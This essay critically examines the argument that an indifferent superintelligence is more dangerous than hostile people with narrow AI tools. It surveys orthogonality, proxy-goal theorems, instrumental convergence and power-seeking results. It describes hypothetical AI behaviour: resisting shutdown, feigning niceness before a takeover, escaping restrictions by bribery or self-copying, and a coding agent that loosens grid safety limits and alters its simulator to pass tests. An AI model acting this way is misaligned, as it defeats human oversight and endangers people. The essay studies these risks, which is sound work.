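# Is an indifferent superintelligence more dangerous than hostile people with narrow AI tools?

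## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

The anthill comparison is a common way of explaining why some researchers fear superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Builders who lay a road across an anthill kill the ants because the anthill is on the route, not because they hate ants. In pursuing its own goal, a superintelligence could likewise take over the land, energy and materials that people live on, and kill them without wishing them harm. The argument often adds that human enemies seem less of a threat, even with AI to help them. Dictators and terrorists may hate their victims, but they breathe the same air, so they have a reason not to ruin the planet.

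A narrow AI tool is a system that people build for one kind of task, such as recognising faces. It acts only when a person uses it and has no aims of its own. The superintelligence in the argument is an optimiser, meaning that it chooses actions by how far they advance some goal. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones".

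### From atoms to anthills

The best-known sentence in this debate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter for an Oxford volume on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for people, who are simply "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People usually quote the line alone, but it comes at the end of a scenario in which an AI has already acquired molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom and copies itself) and can rearrange the solar system with nobody able to oppose it. The sentence explains why an AI with that much power would kill people, but not how it would get the power.

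The chapter mainly argued against imagining machines as people. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that humans fill one tiny circle on a map of all possible minds, so nobody can predict an AI by asking what they would do in its place. This counts equally against expecting hatred or kindness from a machine.

Stephen Hawking used an analogy with ants in October 2015, in a public Reddit question session that Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher asked how to answer students who thought Hawking feared "evil AI". Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", and imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project with an anthill in the area to be flooded. In another answer, he said that an AI could in principle have any goals, but that a very intelligent one would probably try to survive and gather resources as a step towards them.

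In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) warned of a superintelligence "lethally indifferent" to people, which might wipe out a city as readily as people destroy an anthill to build a motorway. Eden added that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and that hunters drove the sea mink extinct without setting out to do so. Eden also proposed that indifference grows with the gap in intelligence, a claim that relies heavily on the comparison with animals.

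Elon Musk gave the image its largest audience in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which Ducharme (2018) reported on that April in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*, Musk said in the film that an AI with a goal would destroy a humanity that stood in its way "as a matter of course without even thinking about it", and added, "We don't hate ants, we're just building a road." Musk later said he meant this as a risk, not a prediction.

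Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, do predict that everyone will die if superintelligence is built, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares complained in an October 2025 interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, that people mishear them as warning of a tiny chance. He expects people to die as a side effect, "just like ants dying under skyscrapers". The book also uses a comparison with orangutans, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts. Most people bear orangutans no ill will and would rather they thrived, but people still clear the forest because they want the land.

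### The argument in five premises

Joined to the claim about human enemies, the argument looks like this:

1. A superintelligence could have goals that give people no weight.
2. Pursuing such goals on a large scale destroys what people need.
3. People could not stop it.
4. Human enemies are restrained by their own need to survive.
5. Narrow tools have no goals and do only what people do with them.

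Therefore advanced AI is strictly more dangerous than narrow AI tools, even when hostile people hold the tools.

The second premise can be stated in economic terms, without assuming a dramatic weapon. Yudkowsky did so in a list of claims he put to the economist Bryan Caplan, who answered them point by point (2016). For an AI that wants only paperclips, the opportunity cost of leaving people alive is the paperclips it could have made from them. *The problem*, in the version posted on the forum LessWrong (2025), makes the stronger claim that most states of the world a superintelligence might try to produce would be incompatible with human life.

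The third premise is that people could not stop such a system. In support, MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that programs for the board game Go went, within about a year, from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI can copy itself almost at once, while people need some 20 years to raise an adult, so they think even an AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would win. They do not claim to know how. AI Frontiers explains that they compare the contest to a game against the chess program Stockfish, because anyone can predict that it will beat a human without predicting a single move.

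Chess supports this premise less than it seems to, because the players start with equal armies, whereas a new AI would start on computers that people own and supply with electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the system could pay people to act for it, blackmail them, break into the software that runs infrastructure and eventually control robots. These are real routes to power, but we can't tell from chess how far a system could get along them before anyone reacted. A Lawfare review of their book lists this among three questions they leave open, along with how hard it is to give an AI the right goals and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

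The fourth premise resembles Yudkowsky's remark in his chapter that few people would push a button they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe. But Yudkowsky was worried about people who are wrong about what the button does, and a wish to survive does not restrain someone who sees no danger.

The fifth premise, about narrow tools, covers fewer systems than a casual reader might think. On the *Resources for Chapter 2* page of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that AI is "just another tool", because modern AI violates assumptions that people usually make about their inventions. Stockfish, a chess engine, is also an awkward case, because it is narrow in what it does but still an optimiser within those limits. MIRI uses it as a model of single-minded pursuit of a goal.

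Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The first premise is only that a superintelligence *could* have such goals, which makes it possibly dangerous but leaves open how likely the danger is. The word "strictly" in the conclusion also rules out any case in which a person with a narrow tool is as dangerous as a superintelligence. But an omnicidal agent, a person or group that wants every human dead, could be as dangerous if the tool were good enough, because the need to survive restrains only those who want to survive.

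### Could something so intelligent have such goals?

The orthogonality thesis claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. It is the standard reply to many people's first reaction, which is that a superintelligence would know better. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, asks readers to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Nearly every point is a possible agent, including a superintelligence whose only wish is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and an agent can use that skill for any end. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent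 for long.

One objection to the thesis is that there may be moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and feel moved to act on. This objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom argues that the thesis holds even if Hume was wrong, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

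Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that someone can plan well without having good sense. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and the argument requires only that a superb planner can have terrible goals. Caplan, who disputed the danger with Yudkowsky, still agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

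The reply works because it defines intelligence so narrowly, but as a result it does not show how likely any combination of intelligence and goal is. As Bostrom notes in a footnote, the thesis makes most combinations logically possible but does not imply that anyone could easily build a superintelligence with a particular goal, including one that respects people. To show that a combination is likely as well as possible, proponents also need a claim about how developers make AI systems.

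The claim is that developers will probably produce a misaligned system, one with goals that differ from those they intended. Companies train their models by rewarding good behaviour, and they cannot write a goal directly into them. MIRI expects training to produce a proxy goal, one that captures only part of what people care about. It draws an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate well, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which helped them eat well until they invented junk food. The analogy shows that a selection process can go wrong in this way, but not how often AI training will, or that the resulting goals would leave people out entirely.

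### Killing as a side effect and killing on purpose

Proponents of the argument call the machine indifferent. Strict indifference means giving human survival no weight, for or against, among one's final goals. Hostility means wanting harm to people for its own sake. Slight concern falls between strict indifference and real care. It means giving human survival a very small positive weight, enough to make a very small sacrifice for it. Proponents do not always rule out slight concern. The *Resources for Chapter 5* page of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls an AI "unlikely to care about us even a small amount", but Soares allowed in the Clearer Thinking interview that it might have some cares that are a little bit about people, and denied that this would lead to a happy ending.

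A strictly indifferent system could kill by accident or on purpose. An accident here means a side effect, a change in the world that is neither the goal of an action nor a means to it. In Hawking's example, a hydroelectric dam floods an anthill. The flooding of the anthill is a side effect because the dam would produce the same electricity if no ants had ever lived in the valley.

MIRI also describes an AI that would remove people deliberately, as a step in its plan. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, then people who get in its way are obstacles "in the same way that a wall counts as an obstacle", and so are people who might shut it down or change its goal. It would remove them without hating them, much as Stockfish captures a piece. Yudkowsky's line about atoms is another example of deliberate harm, since it describes people as raw material. Eden's pigs and sea minks are also examples,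 because people killed them for meat and fur, whereas builders have no use for dead ants.

The difference affects who is in danger and when. Just as ants a mile from a road survive its construction, people far from the machine's building sites would survive until the construction or its waste reached them. A system acting to prevent interference would look for people able to interfere, wherever they were, and might start before it had built anything. It would have no reason to act against people who could not affect its plans.

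Eden also uses "indifference" to describe a well-meaning superintelligence that does not know what people value. Such a system might decide that the best thing for humanity is to keep everyone on hallucinogenic drugs. Calling this indifference is confusing, because the system does give people weight but misunderstands what is good for them, and so pursues a proxy goal.

### Two comparisons in one conclusion

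The conclusion compares an indifferent superintelligence with hostile people who have narrow AI tools. These differ in both attitude and capability, and the argument leaves out the other two combinations, a hostile superintelligence and indifferent people with narrow tools.

| | Superintelligence | Narrow AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent** | A system builds over the places where people live | A company runs a tool without caring whom it harms |
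| **Hostile** | A system wants people to suffer, or serves someone who does | An enemy uses a tool to help make a weapon |

Moving from the top left of the table to the bottom right changes both motive and capability. If the superintelligence turns out to be more dangerous, the extra danger could come entirely from its capabilities rather than its indifference.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "malevolence". When Eden writes that the risks of AI arise from indifference and not from malevolence, the word refers to a malevolent machine, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films, which Eden dismisses as fantasy. The sentence compares an indifferent superintelligence with a malevolent one and does not address how dangerous hostile people are. Eden takes hostile people seriously, and a page later quotes an open letter warning that autonomous weapons would reach terrorists, dictators and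 warlords.

Musk's film interview also covers people who control a superintelligence. Before making the anthill comparison, Musk warned that a company or small group with a superintelligence "could take over the world", and that an AI dictator, unlike a human one, would never die. Live Science reports the takeover warning and the anthill comparison side by side, but the takeover requires an AI that does what its owners want, while in the anthill comparison the AI harms people because it doesn't.

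## How can pursuit of an unrelated goal kill people?

The argument's second premise is that a system pursuing its own goal on a large scale would destroy what people need to live. Proponents have described several physical ways this could happen, in each of which the system can already build on the scale of a planet.

### Fuel, sunlight, heat and rivals

Living things store energy that can be released by burning them. Soares argued in 2023 that this alone gives an indifferent AI a reason to consume the biosphere, meaning everything alive on Earth. He guessed from memory that burning a square metre of it would release about ten times the energy that a square metre receives from the Sun in a day. That is roughly right for land. A square metre of land carries about 6 kilograms of dry plant matter on average, which would release about 110 megajoules, and it receives about 16 megajoules of sunlight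 a day. Burning all the plants on land would therefore provide a one-time supply of energy equal to about a week of the sunlight that land receives.

Soares argues that a system able to mine asteroids would also harvest the biosphere, even though the biosphere holds little energy by comparison, as long as it yields more energy than harvesting it uses. He adds that even a small head start is worth having, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. This argument works if the system has machinery to spare. If machinery is scarce, the system would first send it where it would gain the most, which might not be the biosphere.

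People would also die if the machines left living things alone but took the sunlight. Soares imagines a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures its whole output and leaves the Earth to freeze. The Earth receives less than a two-billionth of that output, but a strictly indifferent system would have no reason to leave a gap for it. Enclosing a star would be an enormous project, but Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a scenario that needs only the Earth's surface. Nanotechnology factories cover the planet, perhaps within days or weeks, with solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing centres with cooling towers, and rocket launchers, and people die because none of their habitat remains.

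Industry on this scale would also give off heat. MIRI thinks that if machinery copied itself fast enough, its heat and waste products could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. By a rough calculation, eleven doublings would bring 20 terawatts to about 41,000, a third of the absorbed sunlight, and would warm the planet by almost 20°C even before feedbacks such as extra water vapour. That would take eleven weeks if the machinery doubled every week, but more than four centuries at the pace of the most recent doubling of human energy use, which took about 40 years. MIRI's "few months" therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the machinery can copy itself. The extra energy would also have to come from nuclear fuel or collectors in space, because panels on the ground mostly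 use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

A system might also kill people on purpose, to stop them from building a second superintelligence with different goals. Soares concedes that people alone might not threaten the first one, but they have just shown that they can build superintelligences. He thinks removing them would be easier than making everything the system builds safe against any future competitor. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a takeover in which an AI improves itself, pretends to be nice while it prepares in secret, and then acts openly, "perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition".

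The same summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's advantage over people to a human's advantage over a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but have never controlled how many mice there are. This objection applies most directly to deliberate killing, because the system would have to overcome people who are trying to survive.

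Removing a threat doesn't always require killing anyone. A system could wreck the chip factories and data centres that a rival would need, and leave people their farms. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) compares the choice between killing people and keeping them harmless to the choice between executing a criminal and imprisoning one. It suggests that execution takes fewer resources, and that an AI would prefer imprisonment only if its developers had already given it some human values. Whether killing would take fewer resources depends on how hard it would be to keep people harmless, and nobody has worked that out.

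Bostrom also mentions that an AI might take human brains apart and scan them if they contained information it could use. The table sorts the routes by whether people's deaths serve the system's plan.

| Route | How people die | Side effect or deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Burning plants and animals for energy | They lose their food | Side effect |
| Using human bodies or brains | The system takes them apart | Deliberate |
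| Taking the sunlight | The Earth freezes and crops fail | Side effect |
| Covering the land with industry | They lose farmland, or heat and pollution kill them | Side effect |
| Preventing a rival system | The system attacks them | Deliberate |

### What happens to things that a goal leaves out

In all the side effects in the table, the system's goal covers some features of the world and omits others that need the same land, energy or matter. The system gains by moving these resources from what its goal omits to what it includes. More generally, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that an optimiser whose goal depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be very bad for people if they care about one of those variables. Russell compared this to King Midas, who wished for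 everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model contains a human and a robot. The state of the world consists of L attributes, numbers that measure the things the human values, and the human's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint function C also rises with every attribute, and only states in which C is zero or less are possible. Resources are therefore limited, and once C reaches zero, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lower bound.

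The human gives the robot a proxy goal that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final. This needn't be a disaster, because the lower bound might be comfortable.

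Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. Pick any level of utility u, however terrible. The robot will eventually leave the human at or below u if two things are true:

- Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. (Formally, the set of states with C ≤ 0 and U ≥ u is compact, meaning closed and bounded, and this must hold for every u.)
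- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all possible states that leave the human with at least u. The robot can still beat that score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute. The highest scores must therefore lie in states where the human has less than u, and a robot that keeps optimising ends up there, whichever optimisation method it uses and whichever attributes the human chose to include. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the compactness condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can maximise while the human's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

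Diminishing returns are the most familiar reason for the compactness condition to hold. A hungry person gains a lot from a loaf of bread, and someone with a hundred loaves gains almost nothing from another. If every attribute works like this, with the benefit per unit of resources falling towards zero, then piling more and more into a few attributes must eventually cost more than it brings. (The formal version also requires that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to the constraint, and that no attribute becomes almost free to increase.)

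Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same thing happens with every other pair of these attributes. Because of the early rise, designers who tested the system only briefly would conclude that the proxy was a good one.

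### An example with 100 units of land

Suppose people have 100 units of land, with x units for factories and y for farms. The land's true value to them is ln x + ln y. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as its input grows and drops without limit as its input approaches zero. The system maximises only ln x.

| Factories (x) | Farms (y) | Proxy (ln x) | True value (ln x + ln y) |
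|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | about 0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | −4.61 |

An even split between factories and farmland is best for people. From there, the system can raise its score by at most 0.69, even if it takes all the farmland, while people's losses have no limit. As farmland shrinks, people lose more for each gain in the system's score. Moving from 99 units of factories to 99.99 raises the score by 0.01, while people lose about 4.6. The system still makes this change because it raises the score, and its goal doesn't account for people's losses.

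The logarithm is a poor model of starvation, though. If people need at least 20 units of farmland, they will die once y falls below 20, when the formula still gives a fairly high value of 7.38. The theorem is about value falling without limit, but extinction requires only that some necessity falls below a threshold, which could happen long before the system has finished optimising.

Suppose that people have protected 10 units of farmland and the system can't bypass the protection. It stops at 90 units of factories. People get a value of 6.80 instead of one that falls without limit, and the system's score is only about 0.11 lower. A minimum of 0.01 units would leave people with a value of about 0, so the protection has to cover enough farmland for them to live on.

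Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a stricter rule, under which the robot must keep every omitted attribute exactly as it found it. Then any improvement in a suitably chosen proxy is an improvement for the human. If people start with 30 units of land for factories, 50 for farms and 20 unused, the system can build on the unused land and raise the true value from 7.31 to 7.82 without using any farmland. But someone must make the robot protect many things that nobody has written down. If its designers could list them all, they could have included them in the goal.

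Revising the goal is another remedy. Suppose people start with 20 units of factories and 80 of farms, which is worth 7.38 to them. More factories benefit them until the split is even, so the incomplete goal does no harm up to that point. They gain 0.45 if they check the system and stop it then, but they are worse off than when they began if they don't check until the factories cover more than 80 units.

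Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how to revise the goal safely. At each inspection, the human puts into the proxy the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use, which at the start of this example means factories. As long as the world hasn't changed much since the last inspection, higher scores guarantee higher utility. The robot must therefore change the world slowly enough for the human to react in time. It must also be efficient, meaning it doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted attributes. Without that assumption, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the robot off immediately.

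The procedure also requires that the robot doesn't stop the human from changing its goal. That is a lot to assume if a superintelligence would treat such interference as an obstacle, as MIRI expects. Kovarik and colleagues warn that if people constantly correct a system by approving or disapproving of what it does, the system can end up maximising their approval. They still consider such methods promising, but not a complete solution.

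### Goals that are only slightly wrong

The robot in the theorem has a goal that omits something completely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of a system that never delivers what people want, even though its goal includes a large reward for it. The system fails because it is also mistakenly given a small reward for an instrumental goal, one that is useful only as a means to the terminal goal people care about.

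In the example, an agent earns a reward of M for reaching the terminal goal, but then spends a very long time in a common state before it can earn much again, which lowers its average reward. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages M/20 per step forever. If M is 100 and each trip to the terminal goal takes 1,000 steps, the first agent averages about 0.1 per step and the second averages 5. Similarly, a system with a slight preference for collecting resources might collect them indefinitely and never spend them on what its developers wanted. The example proves that a small error can cause this behavior, but not that such errors are common.

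Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much developers would have to tell a system about human preferences to make its goal safe. They study consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome, not how the system reached it. Developers have good reason to use such objectives, because they can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

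Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two robots that know nothing about what people want. One moves at random, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen goal, so it rearranges the world into one where people probably couldn't live. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set somewhere between these two levels of performance. On this definition, a system has to be very capable before a bad goal can do much damage.

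Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the information about human preferences, measured in bits, that a safe goal must contain:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It measures how far the safety threshold is above what a random goal would achieve, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by a small p makes the requirement much larger. Developers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they need to describe a long list of good outcomes instead of just one.

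Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for few power cuts and good results in simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because the grid shuts down parts of itself when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Developers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but they couldn't think of every trick. The researchers estimate that describing one outcome for the grid might take terabytes of data, and a complete list might have to contain millions or billions of outcomes.

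The result depends heavily on those estimates. Suppose that 1 is the best possible score, the safety threshold is 0.5, a random goal achieves 0.01, and p is one in a million. The theorem then requires at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less data than many photographs contain and far less than companies already use to train their models. Because the theorem gives only a minimum, the true requirement could be much higher. But the theorem can show that a safe goal is out of reach only if safe outcomes are far rarer, or particular outcomes far harder to bring about, than this calculation assumes.

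The proof also assumes that learning how good one outcome is tells you nothing about how good any other is. Human preferences aren't like that, since anyone who would hate one flood would hate a slightly different one. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, so that a system can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the requirement could still be enormous, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

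They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even a goal that contains very little information can produce better results than random behaviour if developers limit the system's capabilities by the right amount. Companies already do something like this when they keep a model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or stop training early. In the land example, such a system would be too weak to move far beyond an even split. However, a weaker system also does less good.

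Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that AI companies currently produce. But they acknowledge that companies usually freeze a model's parameters after training, and that a frozen model isn't explicitly maximising an objective when people use it. It might behave as if it were, but their theorems don't establish that. The theorems also don't cover goals that people keep updating.

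### Can a formal model show that everyone would die?

These theorems show that people lose value, but they don't show that everyone dies. Kovarik and colleagues examined what a model would need in order to include the step from lost value to extinction. They gave the name Extinction-level Goodhart's Law to the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. The name comes from an idea in economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much optimisation this would take, or whether anyone could build a system capable of it.

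They break the case for the hypothesis into four premises:

- **A1.** People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
- **A2.** Unless something restrains it, a system with a wrongly specified goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
- **A3.** Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. They might also resist, which would give the system a reason to kill them first.
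- **A4.** Restrictions on what the system can do will fail if it is powerful enough.

To illustrate A4, they imagine a robot that people have told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could promise a human great power in return for following its instructions, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or use some method nobody had foreseen. Real restrictions would be stronger than chalk, but they would still be physical things in the same world as the system.

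Suppose someone claims that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. Nobody could test that claim with a model in which the Moon stands still. Kovarik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each premise, deriving a condition that any useful model must meet and giving examples of models that fail it.

| Premise | What the model must contain | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Human concepts that are not basic building blocks of the model | A game with one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" |
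| A2 | Surroundings that the system can take apart | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
| A3 | An outcome that represents human extinction | A racing game in which the worst event is a boat crash |
| A4 | At least one way round restrictions, such as other agents, self-copying or surprises | A model of the Earth inside the computer game *Minecraft* |

They add that someone must have designed or chosen the model mainly because it resembles the thing under study. Chess, for example, is not a good model of a war between medieval kingdoms. A rigorous proof also requires that outstanding experts be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove it nearly optimal. The real world meets every condition except this one.

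The model behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't meet these conditions. Its attributes are the things people value, so it avoids the difficulty in A1, and none of its states represents extinction. The person can also switch the robot off from outside the world the robot acts on, which excludes most of what A4 covers. The theorem shows precisely why a system would take resources from whatever its goal omits, but the claims about killing everyone and escaping control need other support.

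Kovarik and colleagues want to find out which tools could test the hypothesis, so they take no position on whether it is true and deliberately define it loosely. They suspect that no existing tool can test it. Each condition makes a model more complicated, so a model that met all of them might be too complicated to prove anything about. Experiments might require researchers to build more and more powerful AI, which would be reckless if the hypothesis were true. Current scientific methods might therefore be unable to show whether the danger of human extinction from AI is real.

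They offer this as an unproven possibility. They also suggest dividing the question into smaller ones that simpler models could handle. The waste heat from self-copying machinery would be a good candidate, because engineers don't need to know the goals of the AI running the machinery to study how fast it could double.

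## Would most goals lead a system to seek that much power?

Waste heat and Dyson spheres become dangers only if a system controls industry on the scale of a planet. Few goals are explicitly about industry or control, so anyone who expects a system to seek them must explain why. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, are useful to agents with very different final goals.

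### Common means to different goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that unless its designers take special care, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for people's safety. Nobody would have to program these behaviours, because a robot wins no games while switched off and wins more with more computing power. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge, and points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble without having a drive to do so.

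Bostrom's own version of the thesis has two parts. Some things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He lists five:

- survival
- keeping its final goals unchanged, since a future self with other goals would not work towards the present ones
- better reasoning and more information
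- better technology
- more resources

Bostrom allows for exceptions to most of these. An agent might change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, and one with reliable advisers might not need to be clever itself. But he thinks the case for gathering resources is very strong for a superintelligence with no rivals. Once it could build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single launch could start colonising much of the universe. Even a superintelligence that cared only about one small region of space could use the extra matter to defend that region and to compute better plans for it.

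### A theorem about most goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the thesis. It used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At 0 only the next step counts, and at 1 only the average reward in the long run does. The theorem is about optimal agents, which always choose the plan that earns the most.

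There are infinitely many reward functions, so it isn't obvious what "most" of them means. Turner and colleagues take one reward function and reassign its values to the states in every possible order. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever one they start with, at least as many of these reordered versions fit the claim as contradict it.

Suppose an agent could end up permanently in one of four states. It reaches Off if it lets people shut it down, and it can choose between A, B and C if it stays on. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. A perfectly patient agent heads for the state worth 4. That state is Off in six of the assignments and A, B or C in the other 18, so staying on is best in three cases out of four.

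Swapping the rewards of Off and A turns any order in which Off is best into one in which A is best. Each order that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on. The orders in which B or C is best also favour staying on, so most orders do. The same reasoning applies whenever the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, with the states relabelled.

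The original theorem guarantees only that at least half of the shuffled versions favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, raises that minimum to three-quarters in a toy world like the one above. The share grows with the number of alternatives. If 999 end states required staying on, shutdown would be best in only one case in a thousand. The sequel also covers many agents that don't choose perfectly, as long as changing their settings can redirect them from one goal to another.

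Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in Off can expect a reward of 0.5, while one that can pick the best of A, B and C can expect 0.75. But an optimal agent doesn't always move towards more power. An appendix describes a small world in which the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

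Turner and colleagues' theorem covers staying switched on and keeping options open. They only conjecture that patient agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they haven't proved that a superintelligence would seek power. They also note that designers don't choose reward functions at random.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who cite instrumental convergence often slide between three claims:

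- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would probably pursue power.
- Many agents would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last of these supports the alarm about AI takeover. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek to rule the world, and most would not want to even if they thought they could succeed.

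Proponents usually reply that a misaligned AI would lack such scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, a system must either care far too little about disempowering people or value something else so much that it outweighs that harm.

The known examples of misalignment are much milder. An agent that researchers rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no on moral grounds. Its answer is good evidence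 that the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence about what a much more powerful system would do. Turner had already argued in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that an AI may know what people want without acting on it.

Thorstad also doubts that the theorem can fill the gap in the informal argument. It helps to explain why people might not be able to switch off a system that is trying to disempower humanity, but not why the system would try to do so in the first place. Even an agent with a harmless goal, such as saving the whales, does better by staying on.

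In another objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Off becomes seven such states in the small case, there are ten end states, and staying on is best in only three cases out of ten. By the theorem's way of counting, designers could make entering Dreamland the best choice under most goals just by adding states to it.

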